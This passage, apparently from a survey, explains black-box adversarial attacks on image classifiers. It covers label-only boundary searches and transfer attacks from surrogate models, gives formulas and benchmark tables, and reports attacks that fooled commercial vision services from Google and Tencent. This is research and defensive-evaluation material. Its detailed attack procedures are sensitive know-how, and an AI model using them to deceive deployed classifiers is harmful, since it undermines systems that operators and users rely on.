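with α running from 0 to 1. Somewhere on this line the label changes. A binary search keeps two values, l = 0 and h = 1 at first, and tests the midpoint with each query:

m = (l + h)/2
If φ(z(m)) = +1, set h to m. Otherwise, set l to m.

After k queries, the attacker has located the crossing to within 2⁻ᵏ of the line's length. Returning z(h) ensures that the image still has a suitable label. Under an ℓ∞ norm, the attacker clips the change to smaller and smaller sizes instead of blending the two images.

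Suppose an image has only two pixel values, the attacker changes them by a and b, and the target misclassifies the image whenever 3a − b > 0.8. The attacker starts from the change (1, 1), which causes an error, and repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary. The midpoint (0.5, 0.5) also causes an error, (0.25, 0.25) and (0.375, 0.375) do not, and (0.4375, 0.4375) does. The search converges on (0.4, 0.4), which has an ℓ2 length of 0.57, but the nearest point on the boundary is (0.24, −0.08), with a length of only 0.25. Halving finds the boundary along one line, so the attacker needs another method to find a better line.

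### Walking along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only attack on ImageNet networks that needed no surrogate. At each step, the attacker makes a random change to the image that keeps it at the same distance from the original. If the classifier still gives a label the attacker wants, the attacker moves the image slightly towards the original and queries again. The attacker undoes any move that produces an unwanted label.

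The attacker also uses the labels to set the step sizes. Along a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves should keep a suitable label. If far fewer do, the moves are too long for the boundary's curvature, so the attacker shortens them. The step towards the original shrinks as the image nears the closest point it can reach, and the attack ends when this step approaches zero.

Brendel and colleagues compared the sizes of the final changes in untargeted attacks on 250 ImageNet images. On ResNet-50, the median of the mean squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ for the Boundary Attack, 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, a white-box attack that repeatedly steps to the boundary as if it were flat. The order was the same on VGG-19 and Inception v3. In a targeted test on VGG-19, the Boundary Attack's changes were about 30% longer than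 those of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The attack used about 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Many of those queries went into shrinking changes that were already hard to see. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a mean squared change of 10⁻⁷ is typically about 0.0003 per value, or a twelfth of one brightness step, which is too small for an 8-bit image file to store. In one targeted example, about 10,000 queries were enough to turn a photograph of a dalmatian into an image that people would recognise as a tiger cat but the network still labelled a dalmatian.

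Attacks that use only labels also get around gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to lead attacks to nearby adversarial examples. Defensive distillation causes gradient masking by training a network so that its probabilities saturate near 0 and 1 and its gradients vanish. FGSM failed on a distilled CIFAR-10 network, but the untargeted Boundary Attack still succeeded, with perturbations about 50% longer than on the undefended network.

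Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, which recognise brands and celebrities, using only the top name each model returned. These models were harder to fool than VGG-19. Most changes to the images had a mean squared size of 10⁻³ to 10⁻², equivalent to changing a typical pixel by 3% to 10% of its full range, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

### Estimating the boundary's normal from labels

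A rejected move in the Boundary Attack costs a query and leaves the image where it was. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds of answer. At an image xₜ on the boundary, the attacker queries B random probes uᵢ of length 1, scaled by a small distance δ, and computes

ĝ = (1/B) Σᵢ φ(xₜ + δuᵢ) uᵢ

The attack adds the probes that still get an adversarial label and subtracts the others, so the sum tends to point towards the adversarial side. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which extends the attack to classifiers with random outputs, treats ĝ as an estimate of the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it.

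In the two-pixel example, the normal is (3, −1). The attacker tries four probes at the crossing (0.4, 0.4). The probes along (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) cause errors, and the one along (0, 1) does not. Labels give only the sign of each slope, so the attacker scales each probe to length 1, adds the three that cause errors and subtracts the other. The result is (2.41, −1), which has a cosine of 0.998 with the true normal. An attacker with scores would have needed only the probes along (1, 0) and (0, 1), because their slopes, 3 and −1, are the components of the gradient.

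Each round of HopSkipJump has three steps:

1. Find the boundary between the current image and the original by binary search.
2. Estimate the normal there, using 100√t probes in round t.
3. Move along the estimate by the current distance to the original divided by √t, halving the move until the label is suitable.

In the first round of the example, the attacker moves 0.57 along the estimated normal and then searches back towards the original. The new crossing is at about (0.29, 0.06), and its length of 0.29 is already close to the minimum of 0.25.

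Labels are surprisingly informative once the attacker has reached the boundary. If the boundary is flat there, the typical cosine between the estimated normal ĝ and the true normal is √(2B/(πd)) for B probes in d dimensions. With k exact slopes, it is √(k/d). The cosine from labels is therefore about 0.8 times as large when B = k, and the attacker can make up for the missing scores with about 57% more probes.

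Getting close enough to the boundary is harder. A ResNet-50 input image has d = 150,528 values, and a random probe of length δ typically moves only δ/388 along the normal. If the image is much further than that from the boundary, the classifier gives nearly all the probes the same label. Chen and colleagues therefore continue the binary search until the gap is a fraction d^(−3/2) of the starting distance, which takes about 26 queries. They also subtract the average label from each φ, which reduces the noise when most probes fall on one side.

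The probes must also be short, because the error from curvature can grow with δd. Chen and colleagues set δ to the distance from the original divided by d. For a change with an ℓ2 length of 10, each probe has a total length of about 0.00007, so rounding to 8 bits is a problem, as it is for NES.

### Searching over directions

A different approach replaces the label with a quantity that varies smoothly. For a direction v of length 1, let

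g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which x + rv has a suitable label

The function g(v) gives the distance to the decision boundary along a direction v, which a binary search can measure. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest g. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this formulation to the OPT attack, which estimates the gradient of g from its values. OPT needs many queries because each finite difference requires new binary searches.

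Sign-OPT saves queries by checking only whether a small change of direction brings the boundary closer. If the boundary is simple enough, this takes one query. The attacker tests an image at the old distance along the new direction, and if it gets a label the attacker wants, the boundary is closer that way. Sign-OPT typically tries 200 random changes n to the current direction v. It adds up sign(g(v + τn) − g(v)) · n, where g is the distance to the boundary along a given direction and τ is a small step, then moves v in the opposite direction to the sum.

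RayS searches only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, without estimating gradients. These directions point to the corners of the ℓ∞ region, where strong white-box attacks tend to end. The attacker starts with all entries at +1, flips the signs in one block, and keeps the flip if the boundary is closer in the new direction. The blocks start large and halve in size after each pass. In the two-pixel example, the direction (1, 1) meets the boundary at r = 0.4. Flipping the second sign gives (1, −1), which meets it at r = 0.2, the smallest possible ℓ∞ change.

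Most of the remaining queries go to measuring distances. *ADBA* (2024) compares two candidate directions without finding exactly where either crosses the decision boundary. The attacker tests both at the same distance. If only one has a suitable label there, that direction is better. If both do, the attacker reduces the distance until the results differ or a step limit is reached. One version uses the median of a distribution of boundary distances as the test distance, since a middle value is likely to separate the two directions.

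The large blocks are essential to such searches. Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for sign directions drawn at random, but they estimate that on a small CIFAR-10 image it would take about 15 trillion draws to have an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient. In their tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, the cosine between the search direction and the gradient's signs rose steadily when the search used blocks. RayS thus approaches the direction of an FGSM step without estimating a gradient.

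### A score made from labels

In their paper on limited queries, Ilyas and colleagues adapted NES to work with restricted outputs. Their targeted attack starts with an image of the target class, so that the target label is among the top k. The attacker clips this image to within 0.5 of the original at every pixel value, then alternates between raising the target's score with NES steps and tightening the limit, while keeping the target label in the top k.

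If the target returns no scores, the attacker needs a substitute for the probability. Ilyas and colleagues first define a score from the target label's rank,

R(x′) = k − rank(t | x′)

where t is the target label, and then average it over noisy copies of the image:

S(x′) = E[R(x′ + η)]

Each entry of η is a random number between −μ and μ. When the attacker sees only the top label, S is, apart from a constant, the share of copies that the target model labels t. An image deep inside the region for t keeps its label under almost any small change, while an image near the boundary loses it in many copies. S therefore measures how robust the label is to small changes, and the attacker can follow the gradient of S. However, because μ was only 0.001, S varies only very near the boundary.

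In the targeted tests on Inception v3 reported earlier, the label-only attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries, about 54 times as many as the attack that also used the top label's score, which needed a median of 49,624.

Nearly all of this difference comes from the averaging. The label-only attack used 50 copies to compute each value of S, and each NES estimate needed 50 such values, or 2,500 queries. Dividing the medians by the queries per estimate gives roughly 1,000 steps for both attacks. HopSkipJump would make better use of the same 2,500 labels by getting each from a different probe. On a flat boundary in Inception v3's input space, its estimated direction would have a typical cosine of 0.077 with the normal, compared with about 0.01 for NES with 25 pairs of probes, even if S is exact.

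Ilyas and colleagues also applied the partial-score attack to Google Cloud Vision. The service returned a varying number of labels, with confidence scores that were not probabilities, and published no full list of its labels. The original photograph showed skiers, and "dog" was not among its labels. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and altered it towards the skier photograph, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The resulting image looked like the skiers, but its top label was "dog", at 91%. The correct labels "snow" and "winter" remained on the list. This shows that a targeted attack on a commercial service was possible, but a single image with no reported query count is little evidence of how often the attack would work or how many queries it would need.

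### Small changes and fixed budgets

Researchers usually report a median distance for attacks that minimise the change to an image, and a success rate for attacks that must stay within a fixed budget. A median below the budget ε means the attack succeeds on more than half the images, but it does not give the exact rate. Suya and colleagues find that gradient estimation is generally better at minimising the change, while gradient-free search tends to do better under a fixed budget, especially an ℓ∞ budget.

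Chen and colleagues ran three attacks on a ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet images. The table gives the median ℓ∞ distance after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.262, 0.234, 0.030 | 0.615, 0.596, 0.326 |
| OPT | 0.287, 0.271, 0.248 | 0.872, 0.615, 0.486 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.057, 0.017, 0.007 | 0.329, 0.219, 0.091 |

With a perturbation budget of 0.05, untargeted HopSkipJump would succeed on more than half the images after 5,000 queries, but the targeted version would not do so even after 20,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that the targeted attack may get stuck because it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class.

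Success at low query counts depends heavily on the starting direction. Liu and colleagues build theirs without queries from the original image's frequency content, because networks tend to be sensitive to the frequencies that vary most within an image. On ResNet-50, the median ℓ∞ distance to the boundary was 0.069 along these directions, compared with 0.341 for Gaussian noise and 0.533 for RayS's starting direction. Their attack, DPAttack, then flips groups of neighbouring entries that share a sign, which preserves the pattern's structure.

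The next table shows untargeted success on ResNet-50 for 200 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and different query limits.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

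The HopSkipJump figures are suspiciously low. The HopSkipJump paper reports a median distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on the same type of network, which implies a success rate above 50%, not the table's 21%. The settings or the version of the attack may differ, so the table is better evidence for how the sign searches rank against each other than for their lead over HopSkipJump.

For untargeted attacks under this budget, labels are now almost as useful as scores. With the 5,000-query limit, DPAttack, which uses only labels, averaged 180 queries with a median of 39. Square Attack, which uses scores, averaged 73 with a median of 11 on ResNet-50. Both had a 100% success rate. The two tests used different images, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the label-only and full-score attacks of 2018.

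Commercial services were just as vulnerable to untargeted attacks. Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack and ADBA with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. On Google Cloud Vision, DPAttack succeeded on every image they tried, with a median of 21 queries, and ADBA succeeded on 53%. On a Tencent service, DPAttack succeeded on 75% and ADBA on 33%. Changing an image's label to any other is much easier than getting skiers labeled as a dog, particularly on a service with thousands of labels, many of which overlap.

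A surrogate also helps when queries are few. Park and colleagues take gradients from a surrogate at several points between the original and an adversarial image, and choose the one that brings the adversarial image closest to the original. Once these gradients stop helping, the attack switches to HopSkipJump's label-based estimate. In untargeted attacks on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-18 surrogate, this method succeeded on 65.5% of images within 100 queries and 80.9% within 1,000, compared with 2.2% and 40.8% for HopSkipJump. On the newer EfficientNet-b3, the surrogate-guided attack succeeded on 33.8% and 55.2%. These tests allowed perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 10% of the image's norm. For a typical image of this size, that is roughly 19, almost four times the ℓ2 budget of 5 used in other tests.

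Targeted attacks remain far more difficult. A sign search has to start with a direction that reaches the target class, and such directions are rare. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested directions made from the signs of the difference between an original image and a photograph from another class. On a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, 10.1% of these directions led to the target class when the photograph came from that class, and only 0.5% when it came from a different one. The paper's attack creates many variants of a target-class photograph by adding noise, rotating, cropping or recolouring it. It tests each resulting direction with a single query, then uses RayS to refine the first that reaches the target class.

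The table shows targeted success on DenseNet-121 for 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2.

| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sign-OPT | 1.4% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| GuidedRay, one photograph | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| GuidedRay, 30 photographs | 36.2% | 50.9% | 71.3% | 77.4% |

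RayS receives no photograph of the target class, which explains much of its failure. Extra photographs nearly double GuidedRay's success at 5,000 queries, a larger gain than a better search gives. But the attacks may change the image by up to 51 brightness steps, four times the budget Ilyas and colleagues used, so these rates do not show that a few thousand labels are enough for the task that took 2.7 million in 2018. Adversarial training also remains effective here. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, it cut GuidedRay's targeted success on a ResNet-50 from 81.0% to 5.7%.

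### Why partial scores have helped so little

Suya and colleagues found that attacks designed to use both the top label and its score mostly did worse than an attack that used only the label. Seeing the score should never put an attacker at a disadvantage, because the attacker can always ignore it and run a label-only attack.

Seeing only the top few scores is a problem for targeted attacks. In an untargeted attack, the true label stays on top until the attack succeeds, so its score is always visible and many full-score methods work unchanged. For targeted attacks, Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to start from an image of the target class and move gradually toward the original, as NES does with partial scores. NES's rule for when to tighten the limit on distance from the original did not work with random squares, so they replaced it with a threshold that halves after ten unsuccessful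 attempts.

They then compared the attacks under the top-score set-up of Ilyas and colleagues, allowing up to 100,000 queries. The adapted Square Attack clearly outperformed NES as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip beat the adapted Square Attack over most of the query range. SignFlip is a random search that keeps the target label on top throughout and uses only the label, not its score.

The most likely explanation is that top-k methods are underdeveloped. Of the 164 attacks that Suya and colleagues classified, only the one by Ilyas and colleagues was designed for top-k scores, although commercial services often return such scores. The top score clearly carries useful information, since it cut the median number of queries about 54-fold among NES attacks, but SignFlip's better search method outweighed that advantage.

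Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time after 10,000 queries, while attacks that see every score almost always succeed. They report a success rate of just over 30% for their adapted attack but don't say how many queries it used.

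## Transfer attacks from a surrogate model

The simplest way to make a transfer attack is to run a strong white-box attack on the surrogate, but the resulting image often fails to fool other networks. Wang and colleagues tested about a hundred transfer attacks under shared conditions. Most of the attacks use a ResNet-50 surrogate and 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. The targets are three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. Unless stated otherwise, the success rates below come from this benchmark and are for untargeted attacks without queries. They include clean errors, which are images the target already misclassifies before the attack.

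### Overfitting to the surrogate

Ten steps of iterated FGSM fool the surrogate, which supplies the gradients, on 99.6% of images, far more than a single FGSM step does. But the ten-step attack transfers less well. It fools VGG-16 on 36.5% of images and the vision transformer ViT on 7.5%, compared with 54.6% and 11.9% for the single step.

This resembles overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold for new data. Here the image is fitted to the surrogate, and the target model plays the role of the new data. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* attributes the problem to iteration, which fits the change to the image too closely to the surrogate's local gradients. Ten small steps can follow fine detail in the surrogate's loss that one large step misses, and other networks share little of that detail.

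The step size probably contributes too. Ten steps of 1.6/255 add up to 16/255, so a pixel value changes by the full 16/255 only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. After six steps up and four down, it has moved by 3.2/255. A single FGSM step changes every pixel value by the full 16/255, except near black and white.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes most of the remedies with one formula:

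maximise E[ℓ(fₛ(T(x + δ)), y)] over all changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here fₛ is the surrogate, T is a random transformation of the image and ℓ is the loss. The attacker can change any of these three, or the method used to search for δ.

### Steadier gradients and flatter regions

The simplest change to the search is momentum, a running sum of past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y)/‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁
xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

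The factor μ sets how much of the old sum to keep, and dividing by the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) gives every step's gradient equal weight. Suppose one pixel's normalised gradient alternates between 3 and −2, in some small unit, and μ is 1. Over four steps, iterated FGSM moves the pixel alternately up and down, so it ends where it began. With momentum, the running sums are 3, 1, 4 and 2, which are all positive, so the pixel moves up every time. Momentum raises success to 57.9% on VGG-16 and 14.5% on ViT.

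Variance tuning also averages over space. It compares the gradient at the current image with the average gradient at random points nearby:

V(x) = E[∇L(x + r, y)] − ∇L(x, y)

where r is a small random change. The attacker adds V(xₜ) to the gradient before the momentum update. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, the gradient at xₜ itself then cancels, leaving only the neighbourhood average. Features of the loss that are narrower than the neighbourhood mostly disappear from this average. Success rises to 70.8% on VGG-16 and 31.9% on ViT, but every sampled neighbour costs another pass through the surrogate.

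A further group of methods looks for flat regions, where the loss stays high all around the image. Imagine a surrogate loss with a narrow peak of height 10 and a broad plateau of height 6. If the target's loss has the same shape but lies slightly to one side, an image at the peak may miss the target's peak entirely, while an image on the plateau still works. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) builds this into the objective:

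maximise over x′ the minimum of L(x′ + n, y) over all n with ‖n‖∞ ≤ εₙ

The inner step finds the small change n that weakens the attack most, and the outer step raises the loss under that change. PGN, another of these methods, penalises large gradients because the loss changes slowly where its gradient is small. MEF combines the max-min idea with sampling. It searches nearby points for those worst for the attack and reuses gradients from the outer step to limit computation.

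| Method | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |
| RAP | 99.9% | 87.8% | 23.8% |
| PGN | 98.7% | 88.7% | 50.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |

MEF has the best average of the gradient methods, but flatness does not fully explain transfer success. RAP explicitly seeks flat regions and variance tuning does not, yet RAP beats variance tuning by 17 points on VGG-16 and trails it by 8 on ViT. The kind of flatness an attack measures may also matter. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) distinguishes a loss that changes little nearby from a gradient that stays small nearby. Its attack seeks both, and it had the highest success of the gradient attacks compared on all six pairs of surrogates tested.

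### Transforming the input

The attacker can also compute gradients on altered copies of the image. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, write the averaged gradient as

g = (1/N) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(φⱼ(x), y)

where each φⱼ is a random transformation, such as a rotation. The gradient runs back through the transformation, so it still shows how to change the original image. Because a network that first rotates its input computes a different function of the image, N transformations act somewhat like N surrogates that share their weights. A change that works on all of them depends less on exactly how the surrogate responds to one alignment of the pixels.

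Early methods transform the whole image. DIM randomly resizes it and pads it back to full size. TIM optimizes the perturbation to work across small shifts of the image. If shifting the image only shifts the gradient, averaging gradients over shifts is the same as blurring one gradient, so TIM needs only one backward pass per step.

Later methods make local changes to the image. BSR cuts it into blocks, shuffles them and rotates them slightly, and DeCoWA warps the image elastically. L2T, from *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), keeps a list of operations with a probability for each. At every step, the attacker samples combinations of operations, updates the image and then adjusts the probabilities.

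The table shows these methods, each combined with momentum. It also shows OPS, which samples both transformations and random noise and requires more computation. DiffPure is a defence that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean each image before the target classifies it.

| Transformation | VGG-16 | ViT | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| Resizing and padding (DIM) | 71.0% | 27.5% | 19.9% |
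| Shifting (TIM) | 57.9% | 15.3% | 32.3% |
| Block shuffling (BSR) | 96.8% | 54.3% | 32.4% |
| Warping (DeCoWA) | 98.7% | 59.8% | 41.3% |
| Learned mixture (L2T) | 95.1% | 63.2% | 42.1% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 88.9% |

TIM barely raises the success rate of attacks on undefended networks but more than doubles it against DiffPure, perhaps because DiffPure's cleaning removes smooth changes less easily than fine noise. A ranking of attacks on undefended networks may therefore not hold for defended ones.

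More varied transformations do not always improve transfer. Liang and colleagues attacked ConViT, a transformer with some convolution-like structure, from a ResNet-50 with the same budget of 16/255. Momentum alone succeeded on 13.7% of images. Adding affine transformations, which keep parallel lines parallel, raised this to 41.3%, and perspective transformations, which mimic a change of viewpoint, raised it to 49.3%. Elastic deformation allows far more variation but reached only 23.0%. Strengthening the perspective changes raised average success over eight networks, including the surrogate, from 76.2% at the mildest setting to 82.9%, but success fell to 78.1% at the strongest. Strong distortion probably leaves a picture the surrogate can hardly recognise, so its gradient carries little information about the original.

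### OPS and what it costs

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, introduced OPS, short for operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation. They compare it to data augmentation, which helps a model generalise by training it on altered images. OPS alters the model instead, replacing the surrogate f with many variants of the form

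f′(x) = f(op(x + δ))

where δ is random noise and op is a random transformation. Each of its T steps works as follows:

1. Compute the surrogate's gradient at the current image.
2. Draw Nₑ noise patterns from ℓ∞ balls whose radii run from half the perturbation budget to three times the budget.
3. For each pattern, draw Nₚ transformations. Each is a chain of one to four basic operations, such as resizing with padding or scaling the pixel values.
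4. Compute the gradient through every combination of noise and transformation.
5. Average all the gradients, apply the momentum update and return the image to the allowed region.

The noise can exceed the budget because it serves only to compute gradients and is not part of the finished image. The number of backward passes is

T · (Nₚ · Nₑ + 1)

With ten steps, this takes 260 passes for five samples of each kind, 1,010 for ten and 9,010 for thirty, compared with ten passes for iterated FGSM. Guo and colleagues used a ResNet-18 surrogate to attack ViT with a budget of 16/255, and the three settings succeeded on 58.7%, 71.2% and 76.3% of images. Going from five samples to ten raised the success rate by 12.5 points for about four times the computation, while going from ten to thirty raised it by only 5.1 points for about nine times as much. Gains levelled off at around 20 samples of each kind.

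With a small compute budget, OPS performs worse than DIM and DEM, an extension of DIM that averages over several resizing factors. Guo and colleagues explain that a small random sample often leaves out resizing with padding, the most useful operation on their list.

Liang and colleagues timed several methods on a single RTX 3090 graphics card with a ResNet-50 surrogate. BSR took 0.73 seconds per image, OPS 6.3 and L2T 8.1. All three are practical for an attacker with a few images, because the computation doesn't involve the target and its operator can't limit it as they could limit queries.

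OPS's lead over other methods is less certain than it appears in the benchmark. When Liang and colleagues ran OPS and L2T from a ResNet-50 with the same budget, OPS fooled ViT on 79.5% of images and L2T fooled it on 73.6%, a gap of 6 points compared with 27 in the benchmark. The two tests used different image sizes and step sizes, and may also have used different network weights or sample counts. Wang and colleagues warn that recent ResNet weights in a widely used software library are noticeably more robust than the old ones.

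The theory behind OPS explains little of its success. Guo and colleagues argue that the target lies close to the surrogate in the space of all classifiers, so sampling near the surrogate approximates sampling possible targets. But they define the distance between two classifiers as the difference between their average losses, so two networks with equal average loss are at distance zero even if they misclassify entirely different images. Any accurate target is close by this definition, whether or not it shares the surrogate's weaknesses, so the support for OPS comes from the experiments.

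### Attacking intermediate features

The usual loss depends only on the surrogate's final output. Feature attacks aim at an intermediate layer, on the idea that different networks detect similar parts of an object even if they combine them differently. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) lowers a weighted sum:

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ · Fᵢ(x′)

Fᵢ is the i-th value in the chosen layer, and wᵢ estimates how much it supports the true label. The attacker computes wᵢ by averaging the gradient with respect to Fᵢ over copies of the image with random parts masked out. Averaging tends to cancel out features that matter only in one exact version of the image, leaving those tied to the object.

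FIA fools VGG-16 on 71.2% of images, 13 points more than momentum alone, but it fools ViT on only 12.6%, slightly less than momentum alone. Later versions choose the features better. BFA uses images from partway through an attack to separate features that matter only to the surrogate from those likely to matter to other models, and it reaches 94.1% on VGG-16 and 52.7% on ViT. P2FA perturbs the important features directly and then changes the pixels to match. It does better than BFA on VGG-16 (97.9%) but worse on ViT (43.7%). All three methods fool VGG-16 more often than ViT, as one would expect if a ResNet's intermediate features resemble those of another convolutional network more than those of a transformer.

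### Changing the surrogate or its backward pass

An attacker controls the surrogate, so they can modify its gradient. In a ResNet, the gradient can flow back through a block's layers or through the shortcut around them. The skip gradient method multiplies the gradient through each block's layers by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.5, the gradient that passes through the layers of ten blocks is scaled to about a thousandth, while the gradient that follows only the shortcuts is unchanged. The method's success rate is 73.2% on VGG-16 and 18.9% on ViT.

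Linear backpropagation (LinBP) changes the treatment of ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Its derivative is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the true gradient ignores every unit that happens to be off. For a block that computes z + W₂ᵀ ReLU(W₁ᵀz), LinBP lets the gradient pass through as if ReLU were absent:

true derivative: I + W₁MW₂
LinBP: I + αW₁W₂

I is the identity matrix, which represents the shortcut. M is a matrix of zeros and ones marking the active units, and α corrects the scale. The forward pass stays the same. LinBP raises success on VGG-16 to 87.7% but does no better than the skip gradient method on ViT. BPA replaces the derivative of ReLU with that of a smooth function. It also spreads the gradient through max-pooling layers, which normally pass it only to the largest input. BPA reaches 96.9% on VGG-16 and 41.4% on ViT.

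Retraining the surrogate can help more. The distribution-relevant attack (DRA) fine-tunes the network so that its gradients match those of the data distribution, which show how to make an image more or less typical of its class. Following these gradients makes the image less typical, and any accurate classifier should be sensitive to that change. DRA succeeds on 96.8% of images on VGG-16 and 75.3% on ViT. It even beats OPS against an adversarially trained model, by 70.8% to 60.9%. Nearly every other attack in the benchmark scores about 40% on that model, largely because it misclassifies some images even without an attack. The attacker only has to fine-tune the surrogate once and can then use it to attack many images.

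The surrogate can also be a transformer. The LL2S attack exploits redundancy in a transformer's attention layers, for example by making attention sparse and shuffling the attention heads. With ViT as the surrogate, it fools VGG-16 on 90.1% of images, ResNet-50 on 76.8%, and Swin, another transformer, on 92.7%.

### Later methods against earlier baselines

Many methods that were reported as the best so far do worse in the benchmark than earlier ones. Wang and colleagues list the methods by date. Of the 21 gradient methods listed after variance tuning, ten have a lower average over the 13 models, and three of those also do worse than plain momentum. One of the three, AI-FGTM, replaces the sign step with a more elaborate update and averages 36.3%, against 38.3% for momentum and 52.7% for variance tuning. Seven of the 15 transformation methods listed after DEM have a lower average than its 68.1%.

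Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons. Authors often leave out strong earlier methods, and several compare a new transformation with gradient methods, which tend to be weaker. The benchmark tests each method on its own, but many of them can be combined, so a method with a low score can still be useful.

The benchmark fixes the perturbation budget and the number of steps, but not the number of gradients per step. Momentum uses one gradient per step, while OPS may use hundreds. Part of the best methods' advantage therefore comes from extra computation, and a weaker method might catch up if it averaged over as many samples.

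### Ensembles of surrogates

If an image fools several networks at once, it is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, turned this idea into an attack on ImageNet networks. For a target label t and k surrogates, they

minimise −log( Σᵢ αᵢ Jᵢ(x′) ) + λ · d(x, x′)

where Jᵢ is the probability that surrogate i gives to t, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and d measures the size of the change. They set λ to zero in practice and controlled the size through the optimiser's learning rate.

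Their test used 100 images that five networks all classified correctly: three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, an early Inception network. In untargeted attacks from one surrogate, the other networks mislabelled between 61% and 95% of the images. With four surrogates, the remaining network mislabelled between 94% and 100%. The four-surrogate attacks also changed the images less, with a root-mean-square size of about 17 brightness steps instead of 23. Both sizes exceed what an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 permits, since that budget limits the change in each pixel value to 16 steps.

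Averaging probabilities has a weakness in targeted attacks. Suppose two surrogates give the target label probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. The average is 0.5, and raising the second probability slightly lowers the loss, −log 0.5, by about the same amount. If the attacker instead averages the two losses, −log 0.98 and −log 0.02, the same increase lowers the result about 25 times as much. Averaging the losses therefore gives more weight to the surrogate that doesn't yet predict the target label. Some of the targeted images that Liu and colleagues made failed on networks within the ensemble, which they attribute to an objective that doesn't require every network to give the target label. Later attacks often average the losses or the raw scores.

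In the benchmark, images made by attacking a plain ensemble of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 fool each member at least 99.4% of the time but fool ViT only 32.2% of the time. The success rate on ViT is more than twice that of momentum using ResNet-50 alone, but no better than that of variance tuning using ResNet-50 alone and less than half that of MEF. The four convolutional networks probably share properties that a transformer lacks, so an image can overfit to all four.

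More elaborate ways of combining the four surrogates do not help much. Averaged over all 13 models, the plain ensemble, which weights the surrogates equally, scores 66.8%. SVRE, which reduces the variance between the surrogates' gradients, scores 66.2%. SMER, which learns the weights, scores 65.3%, and CWA, which looks for weaknesses common to all the surrogates, scores 59.7%. Only AdaEA, which also adapts the weights, scores higher than the plain ensemble, at 67.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that such methods outperform equal weighting, but their table does not support this.

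Two other changes work better. The first, MBA, fine-tunes a surrogate once and samples many sets of weights near the fine-tuned ones, which raises success on ViT to 53.7%. The second combines an ensemble of surrogates with input transformations. Liang and colleagues used four convolutional surrogates and a mixture of perspective changes and resizing, and fooled ViT on 80.1% of images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the same transformations fooled ViT on 64.5% of images.

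### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Most ensemble attacks use about four surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tried up to 64, including convolutional networks and transformers. They ran targeted attacks on 100 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, half the usual size, and tested the results on seven other networks. For T surrogates, success followed

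success rate = α · log T + C

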